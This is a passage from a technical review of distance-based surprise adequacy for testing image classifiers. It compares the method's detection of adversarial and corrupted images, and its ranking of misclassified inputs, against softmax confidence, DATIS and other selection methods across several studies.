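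In the same experiments, which used one preselected layer per network, DSA had the highest AUC-ROC of the three scores in 13 of 19 combinations of dataset and attack, including all five on MNIST. It had the lowest in all four combinations on CIFAR-100. DSA fell furthest behind LSA for BIM-B on CIFAR-10, where DSA reached 0.656 and LSA 0.996. The preselected layer for CIFAR-10 was the sixth, where DSA had also detected BIM-B poorly in the first study.

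### When the alteration is unknown

In practice, a tester rarely knows how someone has altered an image or what has gone wrong with a camera, so they usually can't choose the layer that would detect the problem best. On CIFAR-10, choosing the best layer for each attack would give an average AUC-ROC of 0.860, compared with 0.833 for always using the deepest layer. The average difference is small, but for FGSM it is 0.129. Using all neurons gives a lower average, 0.806, but its worst result is slightly better than the worst result of any single layer.

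When the trace includes all neurons, a large layer can mask an unusual response in a small one, because Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over the whole trace. If every activation differs by 0.1, a layer with 1,600 neurons contributes 16 times as much to the squared distance as a layer with 100.

Recent studies of other detection scores have also found that the best layer depends on the kind of change. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Early layers seemed to work well for images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, while the best layers for images of new classes were later on average.

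Types of corruption also differ in which layers they affect most. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) used 15 types of corruption and a harder task, in which a detector had to separate unfamiliar textures from CIFAR-100 images when both were corrupted. Noise weakened the evidence from deeper layers more, whereas motion blur and changes in brightness weakened the evidence from earlier layers more. Combining layers worked better on average than using any single layer, and the results varied about a third less across corruptions than those of the strongest single layer.

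A change in the mix of people in a dataset may show up most clearly at the end of the network. In two collections of celebrity portraits, *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) divided the average distance between training and test images of one group, such as blond men, by the average distance within that group. For under-represented groups, this ratio was higher in the last hidden layer than in intermediate ones. The paper treats this sensitivity as a drawback because its goal is classifiers that are unaffected by such changes, but a tester trying to detect the changes would want a sensitive layer.

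Choosing which layers to use still seems to be a problem in modern architectures. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) examined a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Early and middle layers helped detect unfamiliar textures and closely related natural categories, but late intermediate layers made unfamiliar scenes harder to detect. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations of layers were similar for the same ordinary dataset but differed between datasets. A tester may therefore find a good combination for one application but can't count on it working for another.

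A simple way to combine layers for DSA would be to compute a score in each layer and flag an image if any score is unusually high. The tester could set the thresholds using unaltered held-out images, as in conformal prediction, and so would need no examples of the alteration. Checking many layers produces more false alarms. If each of eleven layers flags 1% of ordinary images, together they could flag up to 11%. To keep the total below 5%, the tester could set each threshold so that only about 45 of 10,000 held-out images score above it.

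This would make each layer less sensitive, so adding layers that contribute little could worsen detection overall. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* similarly reports that adding earlier layers to the last hidden layer improved its detector's performance on clearly different images, but only up to a point.

### One hundred retrained networks

Training the same network twice gives different weights and activation traces, because the starting weights and parts of the training process are random. A good result from one network could therefore be luck. To check for this, Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST network design 100 times and computed DSA and LSA for each network.

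The score was tested on two kinds of altered images. The adversarial images were generated with FGSM, separately for each network. The corrupted images had more realistic damage, such as changed contrast or extra marks, and were the same for all the networks. The table gives the mean AUC-ROC over the 100 networks, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Altered images | DSA | LSA |
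|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.971 (0.008) | 0.924 (0.014) |
| Corrupted | 0.835 (0.003) | 0.779 (0.008) |

DSA detected both adversarial and corrupted images better than LSA, and its performance varied less between networks. On corrupted images, DSA's lowest AUC-ROC across the 100 networks (0.828) was above LSA's highest (0.795). Both scores were tested on the same networks and images, so luck in training is unlikely to explain DSA's lead on this task.

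Corrupted images were much harder to detect than adversarial ones. A corrupted image had a higher DSA than an original in about five of six pairs, compared with 34 of 35 for an adversarial image. This may be because corruptions aren't designed to change the prediction. The network often still classifies a 3 with reduced contrast as a 3, so DSA still compares it with training 3s. If the network handles the damage well, a low DSA may be reasonable, although it counts against DSA in this test.

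The experiment covers random variation in training but not variation between datasets or network designs. Weiss and colleagues call for tests on noisier data, other models and other layers.

### Larger networks and real use

Most of the direct evidence on detection comes from small images, which measure 28 by 28 pixels in MNIST and 32 by 32 in SVHN and the CIFAR datasets. Kim and colleagues did not run any attacks in their ImageNet experiment.

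Later studies of larger models have mostly measured something other than detection. Li and colleagues tested a version of DSA on a vision transformer with clean, corrupted and adversarial photographs, but they measured how early misclassified images appeared in a labelling order. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to compute surprise without the original training data. The resulting scores had a reported rank correlation of 0.852 with the usual ones on ImageNet and 0.881 on CIFAR-10, but this close agreement doesn't show that either version detects altered images.

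DSA's results on the small datasets give little reason to assume that it would do well on ImageNet. Its AUC-ROC fell from nearly 1 on MNIST to between 0.527 and 0.856 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and on which the network makes far more mistakes. A modern network would be more accurate, which might reduce the false alarms from misclassified originals. Its traces could also have a quite different geometry, so only an experiment can show how well DSA would do.

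The tests also contain as many altered images as originals, which is unlikely in real use. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of altered images and 5% of originals. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of the flagged images are altered. In a pool of 100,000 with only 100 altered images, the same threshold flags 90 of them along with 4,995 originals, so less than 2% of the flagged images are altered. AUC-ROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common altered images are.

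The attacks in these experiments were designed to fool the network but not to keep DSA low. Attacks aimed at the neighbours weakened deep k-nearest neighbours, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that detectors based on distances between activations can fail completely when an attacker accounts for them. An attacker who knew about DSA could look for a perturbation that changes the prediction and brings the trace close to a training input of the new class. The high values on MNIST therefore apply to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

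## How well the score finds misclassified inputs and chooses tests to label

A score can detect altered images well and still be a poor guide to the network's mistakes, because many altered images are classified correctly. A tester with a limited labelling budget might use DSA in three ways, and each has its own measure:

- **Predicting errors.** The tester wants to know which predictions are probably wrong. Researchers measure this by how accuracy changes with the score, or by AUC-ROC with errors as the positive cases.
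- **Ordering inputs for labelling.** The tester wants the errors to come early in the order. The measures count how soon they appear, or how many appear within a fixed budget.
- **Choosing inputs for retraining.** The tester labels the chosen inputs, trains the network further on them and measures its accuracy on other inputs.

A score that does well at the first two may still do poorly at the third. For example, a network may misclassify an image because it is too blurred to recognize, and training on that image may not improve the network.

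### Accuracy at different levels of surprise

In their first study, Kim and colleagues sorted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise. They measured the network's accuracy on the least surprising images, then added increasingly surprising ones until the set included all 10,000. They also did the reverse, starting with the most surprising images, and compared both accuracy curves with the average of 20 random orders. Accuracy fell as they added increasingly surprising images. In the journal version, they found the same pattern for DSA on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet they found it only for LSA and MDSA.

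These curves show that DSA is related to correctness, but they make the relation hard to judge. Each set contains all the images of the one before it, which smooths out local ups and downs. On MNIST, the curve that starts with the least surprising images also has little room to vary, because the network made only 69 errors. Even with a perfect score, accuracy would stay at 100% for the first 9,931 images and then fall only to 99.31%. The curve that starts with the most surprising images is more informative, since with a perfect score it would start at 0%.

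The curves also lack a comparison with softmax confidence, which requires no extra computation. A tester needs to know whether DSA finds errors better than softmax confidence does.

### Retraining on 100 images

In the first study, Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprise could guide retraining. They used four overlapping ranges of surprise, which ran from zero to a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their chosen ceiling. From each range they drew 100 adversarial images at random and trained the network on them for five more epochs (passes through the data). They then measured accuracy on the full set of adversarial images, and repeated the procedure 20 times. They expected wider ranges to give more varied images and therefore better results.

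Their abstract reports that sampling by surprise can improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is a relative gain, and it compares the widest range with the narrowest, not the network after retraining with the network before. On MNIST images altered with FGSM, accuracy was 11.65% before retraining, 15.60% after retraining on images from the narrowest range and 27.69% with the widest. The gain from narrowest to widest is 12.09 percentage points, which is 77.5% of 15.60. (The paper's text gives the last accuracy as 28.69%, but only the 27.69% in its table fits the percentage.)

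The journal version repeated the experiment with newly trained networks and two more datasets. The table shows average accuracy (%) on FGSM images when DSA defined the ranges.

| Network and study | Before | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first study | 11.65 | 15.60 | 19.67 | 26.37 | 27.69 |
| MNIST, journal version | 12.29 | 24.57 | 28.03 | 27.67 | 28.86 |
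| CIFAR-10, first study | 6.13 | 14.86 | 14.64 | 13.81 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10, journal version | 8.01 | 15.63 | 14.78 | 13.98 | 14.02 |
| SVHN, journal version | 3.70 | 7.09 | 7.61 | 7.03 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100, journal version | 13.14 | 12.79 | 12.96 | 12.22 | 12.61 |

The 77.5% gain shrank to 17.5% in the repeat. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest range did best in both studies. On CIFAR-100, retraining made the network slightly worse for every range. Across all attacks, the whole range of DSA gave the best result in seven of ten cases in the first study but in eight of 19 in the journal version. If the width of the range made no difference, we would expect the whole range to do best in about five of the 19.

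Other results differed even more between the two studies. When LSA defined the ranges for C&W images on MNIST, retraining brought accuracy to about 92.5% for every range in the first study, but only to between 11.8% and 15.2% in the repeat. The 20 runs in each study all started from the same trained network, so they do not measure how much the outcome depends on that network.

The design also can't show whether choosing by DSA beats choosing at random, because drawing 100 images from the whole range is almost the same as drawing them at random from all the adversarial images, except for any above the ceiling. If the whole range does better, that shows only that a tester shouldn't restrict the choice to unsurprising images.

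After the repeat, Kim and colleagues began to "caution against only using SA to guide retraining", where SA stands for surprise adequacy. They argue that an input needs high surprise to be useful in retraining, because high surprise suggests that the training data lacked such inputs. But they think high surprise is not enough, because other inputs may matter more.

### Measuring a labelling order

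The usual measure for a labelling order is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). Suppose a tester orders *n* inputs, *m* of which the network misclassifies, and the errors stand at positions *o*₁ to *o*_m. Then

APFD = 1 − (*o*₁ + … + *o*_m)/(*n* × *m*) + 1/(2*n*).

With ten images and errors at positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. A random order gives 50% on average. The best possible order puts both errors first and gives 90% rather than 100%, because the second error can only be found after the first. In general, if *e* is the share of inputs the network misclassifies, the maximum is 1 − *e*/2.

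APFD depends on the same pairs of inputs as AUC-ROC. Every correct prediction placed before an error lowers both, and counting these pairs gives

APFD = 1 − *e*/2 − (1 − *e*)(1 − AUC-ROC).

For a given network and test set, the two measures therefore always rank scores in the same order. APFD values from networks with different error rates are hard to compare, but the formula can convert them.

### Comparison with scores from the output

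Weiss and Tonella ran the most thorough of the older comparisons between DSA and scores computed from the network's output. They trained 100 networks for each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and film reviews. For each dataset, they used an ordinary test set and a mixed set that added an equal number of corrupted inputs. The corrupted reviews contained typing errors, badly chosen synonyms and autocorrect mistakes.

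They tested 39 ways of ordering inputs. Five of them measure the network's uncertainty:

- **Softmax confidence**, subtracted from 1 so that a higher value is more suspicious.
- **DeepGini**, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities.
- **The margin**, the gap between the two highest probabilities, also subtracted from 1.
- **Entropy**, a standard measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes.
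- **Monte Carlo dropout**, which runs the network many times (200 here) with randomly chosen neurons switched off and records how much the predictions vary.

For the probabilities given at the start (0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse), the first three scores are 0.33, 0.49 and 0.57. The table shows the mean APFD in percent. Its last column is the best possible value, estimated from the networks' average accuracy.

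| Test set | DSA | Softmax confidence | DeepGini | Monte Carlo dropout | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 92.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 99.6 |
| MNIST, mixed | 69.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 76.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mixed | 71.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 61.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | Not given | 84.6 |
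| CIFAR-10, mixed | 57.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 | Not given | 82.4 |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 91.9 |
| Film reviews, mixed | 65.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 56.6 | 90.1 |

DSA ranked misclassified inputs earlier than a random order did on all eight test sets, and earlier than the other surprise scores listed with it, including LSA and MDSA. Softmax confidence did better than DSA on all eight. On the ordinary MNIST test set of 10,000 images, the average position of a misclassified image was about 750 with DSA and about 180 with softmax confidence. Converted to AUC-ROC, the results on that set are roughly 0.93 for DSA and 0.99 for softmax confidence. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 set, they are roughly 0.66 and 0.80.

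DSA took 1,012 and 1,143 seconds per test set on the other two image datasets, about as long as on MNIST, and 43 seconds on the reviews. Softmax confidence took one to three seconds, mostly to run the network, which a tester has to do anyway.

Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference among the scores based on softmax. Softmax confidence, the simplest of them, did as well as DeepGini. On the film reviews they all tied at 73.52%, because with two classes the higher probability determines the lower one, so all these scores rank the inputs in the same order.

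### Corrupted inputs and wrong predictions

DSA's largest deficit, 18 points, was on the mixed MNIST set. A likely reason is that it finds corrupted images whether or not the network misclassifies them. The networks' average accuracies imply that they misclassified about 12% of the corrupted images and fewer than 1% of the originals. If a score ranked every corrupted image ahead of every original but ordered the images within each half at random, most errors would be scattered through the first half, and the APFD would be about 72%. That is close to DSA's 69.7% and well below the APFD of softmax confidence.

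The corruption caused more errors on Fashion-MNIST, where the networks misclassified nearly half of the corrupted images. Detecting corruption is therefore a better way to find errors on this dataset, which may be why DSA came within a point of softmax confidence on the mixed set.

Weiss and Tonella deliberately used corrupted images instead of adversarial ones. The 2020 study that introduced DeepGini had used adversarial images, on which DeepGini reached an APFD above 98%. Weiss and Tonella argue that such a test favours any score computed from the output. Most attacks make the smallest change that produces an error, so they tend to stop as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability. An altered 3 might end up with a probability of 0.51 for 8 and 0.48 for 3, which gives high uncertainty under any softmax score. On the mixed MNIST set, DeepGini's APFD was more than ten points lower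 than on adversarial images. Softmax scores still performed best on the test with corrupted images, which Weiss and Tonella consider fairer.

An attack that continues until the wrong class has a probability of 0.99 would make softmax confidence useless for detecting the adversarial images. Results on such images therefore depend heavily on when the attack stops, and are little evidence of how well a score finds ordinary errors.

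### Why DSA and softmax confidence overlap

If the trace comes from the last hidden layer, DSA and softmax confidence start from the same numbers. The class scores are linear functions of that trace, so the distance from the reference point limits how much they can differ. Let *L*(*x*) be the lead of the predicted class *a* over another class *c* for an input *x*, and let *r* be the reference point. With *w*_a and *w*_c as the weight vectors of the two classes,

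*L*(*x*) ≥ *L*(*r*) − ‖*w*_a − *w*_c‖ × dist_a.

The network usually classifies its training inputs with high softmax confidence. A test input with a small dist_a has activations very close to those of a training input, so its confidence must also be high. Low DSA and high confidence will therefore often occur together, although DSA also depends on dist_b.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an input can be far from its reference point without losing any of its lead. In the example with five test inputs, suppose again that class 1 always has a score of 4.8 and that the score of class 2 equals the first neuron's activation. The softmax confidence is 0.96 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.57 for C, so confidence and DSA rank these three in the same order. For D, at (1, 10), the confidence is 0.98, exactly the same as for its reference point at (1, 0), because the two differ only in the second neuron's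 activation, which has no effect on the class scores.

Real networks have many such directions. With ten classes, softmax depends only on the differences between the ten scores, and a move in the last hidden layer can change these differences in at most nine independent ways. Kim and colleagues used a last hidden layer of 128 neurons for MNIST, which leaves at least 119 independent directions that do not affect the output, but Euclidean distance gives them the same weight as the directions that do.

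DSA could add information through those 119 directions, but they may also be why it does worse at finding errors. An unfamiliar input may stand out in them while its softmax confidence remains high. For ordinary inputs, variation in these directions may be mostly harmless, such as a thicker pen stroke, and it then adds noise to the score. Softmax confidence is unaffected by this variation and, unlike DSA, uses the weights that determine the decision boundary.

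A trace from an earlier layer could add more information, since later layers may have discarded part of what it contains. But it is also further from the prediction, so more of the variation in the trace may be unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

DSA can be useful alongside softmax confidence without outperforming it. A direct test would check whether, among inputs that the network classifies with more than, say, 99% confidence, the misclassified ones have a higher DSA than the correctly classified ones. Weiss and Tonella ranked inputs by one score at a time, so their results don't answer this question. Earlier experiments with other distances had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues improved on confidence by learning how to weigh it against an input's neighbours, but in *ShiftGuard*, adding a distance to confidence made the ranking worse.

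### Retraining compared with a random choice

The deficit largely disappears when the goal is retraining. Weiss and Tonella split each test set in two, used each score to choose inputs from one part, retrained the network with those inputs added to its training data, and measured accuracy on the other part. They also tested a random choice of the same size, which the experiment with 100 adversarial images did not include. The table shows the results for the mixed test sets, with gains over the random choice in percentage points.

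| Dataset | Accuracy before | After a random choice | Further gain, DSA | Further gain, softmax confidence | Further gain, DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.68% | 95.52% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.17% | 75.20% | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74% | 65.66% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Film reviews | 80.28% | 81.45% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

DSA did better than random selection in all four cases. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the simple uncertainty scores, though they were slightly better on the mixed reviews. In every row, however, adding randomly chosen inputs raised accuracy by more than the extra gain from choosing them with DSA instead. With ordinary test sets, that extra gain was between 0.04 and 0.24 points.

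DSA may do better here because novel inputs can be useful for retraining even when they don't help a tester find errors. For example, training on a corrupted image that the network already classifies correctly can still help it learn to handle corruption.

### DATIS: several neighbours and their labels

Later methods have used distances to training inputs differently. DATIS (Distance-Aware Test Input Selection), which a different group presented in 2024, ignores the output probabilities and estimates how strongly nearby training inputs support the network's prediction. According to the description in *MetaSel*, it has four steps:

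1. Find the *k* training inputs whose traces are nearest to that of the test input.
2. Give each neighbour *t* the weight exp(−*d*²/τ), where *d* is its distance from the test input and τ is a constant that the tester sets.
3. For each class, add up the weights of the neighbours with that label and divide by the total weight of all *k* neighbours. The result is the support for that class.
4. Divide the support for the best-supported class other than the predicted one by the support for the predicted class.

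A high result means that the training data favour a different class. If all the neighbours have the predicted label, the result is 0.

Unlike DSA, DATIS uses several neighbours and the true labels of the training inputs, and it measures every distance from the test input itself. In these three respects, it is closer to the trust score and deep *k*-nearest neighbours.

With τ = 10 and all four training inputs as neighbours, the five inputs in the plane get DATIS scores of 0.24 for A, 1 for B, 4.2 for C, 0.15 for D and less than 0.0001 for E. C is the most suspicious, while D and E look safer than A. When the nearest neighbour of each class dominates, the score is approximately exp(−(d_other² − dist_a²)/τ), so it depends on the difference between the two squared distances, not on their ratio. For D this difference is 116 − 100 = 16, and it would stay 16 if D moved from (1, 10) to (1, 1000).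 DATIS is designed to find wrong predictions, and its score does not show when an input is far from all the training inputs.

### Fine-tuned networks

*MetaSel* compares DSA with newer methods on networks that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of inputs from a new setting. The study fine-tuned networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on corrupted images. The MNIST network, for example, was trained on 60,000 clean images and then fine-tuned on 6,000 corrupted ones. The study used seven kinds of corruption at three strengths, which gave 68 fine-tuned networks after excluding the cases in which fine-tuning failed.

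The study uses test relative coverage, the number of errors found divided by the largest number that the budget could have found. If a pool contains 500 errors and the tester labels 100 inputs, 60 of which are errors, the coverage is 0.6. The study doesn't use APFD because a tester with a small budget doesn't care how the rest of the pool is ordered. It focuses mainly on budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set.

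*MetaSel* proposes training a small network to predict errors. Its inputs include the raw class scores from the original and fine-tuned networks, and the differences between those scores. The reasoning is that disagreement between the two networks shows where fine-tuning has moved the decision boundary, and that errors are more likely there.

This method did best, and the more relevant result for DSA is which of the ten existing methods came closest. For corruption of medium strength, the study lists the best existing method for 23 networks and four budgets, or 92 cases:

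- A method that trains five extra networks and counts how many disagree with the tested one was best in 43 cases.
- DATIS was best in 27.
- A method that averages the output probabilities of similar test inputs was best in 15.
- Scores based on a single input's softmax probabilities were best in six, and another trained predictor in one.
- DSA, LSA and MDSA were never best.

DSA did better than the other two surprise scores, as it had in Weiss and Tonella's experiments. Its count of zero doesn't show how far it was behind the leaders, because a method that came a close second every time would have the same count.

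DATIS's 27 cases suggest that distances to training inputs remain useful for finding errors, at least in some settings. DATIS differs from DSA in three ways, and any of them could explain its advantage, since the comparison doesn't change them one at a time. The number of neighbours is a good candidate, because Ouyang and colleagues found that averaging over several neighbours worked better than using one. *MetaSel* also notes that DATIS was inconsistent and performed about as well overall as the softmax scores.

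Running times were as follows, in seconds for one test set.

| Network and data | Softmax confidence | DATIS | *MetaSel* | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.7 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 165.1 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 51.0 | 167.4 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 91.4 | 278.0 | 228.4 |

DSA's relative disadvantage in speed shrinks for the largest network, because running the network takes up more of the total time. These times exclude training *MetaSel*'s predictor, which took about 15 minutes for the largest network. All of these times are small compared with the time people need to label images, so computing time alone would not rule out DSA if it found more errors.

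On this evidence, DSA is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. A tester looking for errors would do better to start with softmax confidence and, given more time, try a method that uses several neighbours or several networks. The older experiments used small networks, including CIFAR-10 networks with only 69% accuracy, so their exact figures may not hold for current models. The ranking of the methods has been more stable, and Li and colleagues' preference for output probabilities in 2026 is consistent with it.

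### Adequacy and variety

These comparisons are arguably an unfair test of DSA, because Kim and colleagues proposed it to measure whether tests are adequate, not to predict errors. They wanted a test set to range from familiar to surprising inputs, and such a set will contain many inputs that the network handles correctly.

This is a fair description of surprise coverage, but the work on surprise adequacy also makes claims about errors. Its first research question was whether surprising inputs are harder for the network to classify correctly, and the abstract of the journal version calls surprise "a reliable predictor" of correctness. One reason the abstract gives for scoring single inputs is to rank new inputs by how likely they are to reveal faults. It is therefore reasonable to test DSA against other predictors of errors.

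The evidence that surprise coverage measures test adequacy is weaker than the evidence that DSA finds misclassified inputs. In the first study, Kim and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial images from five attacks to the ordinary test set. On MNIST, DSA-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage barely rose. On CIFAR-10, surprise coverage rose from 66.2% to 84.1%. But adding inputs can never lower coverage, and they did not add 5,000 ordinary images for comparison. The 2024 study avoids this problem by using test sets of equal size, but its results for surprise coverage were mixed.

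A second reply is that ranking inputs by likely error can fill the top of the list with near-copies. If 40 of the first 50 images are slanted 7s that the network misclassifies as 1s, the tester labels 40 images but finds only one weakness. This order would still get a high APFD, because Weiss and Tonella follow the usual practice of counting each misclassified input as a separate fault. Their comparison therefore can't show which score reveals more kinds of fault, and they leave diversity among the selected tests to future work.

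The objection applies equally to a ranking by DSA. The score compares an input with the training data, not with other test inputs, so two identical images always get the same DSA and are ranked next to each other. Surprise coverage would keep only one of them, but it would also treat images of a cat and a dog as duplicates if their scores fell in the same interval.

In Weiss and Tonella's results, selecting MNIST images for this kind of variety, by filling the intervals of surprise as quickly as possible, gave an APFD of roughly 65%, compared with 92.5% for starting with the highest DSA. The lower figure might be acceptable if the errors found were more varied, but APFD doesn't measure variety. Retraining is a better test because a network should learn little from near-copies. When used to choose retraining data, DSA matched the softmax scores but didn't clearly beat them. A more direct experiment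 would group the errors by cause, such as slant, blur or poor light, and count how many groups each score finds for the same number of labels.
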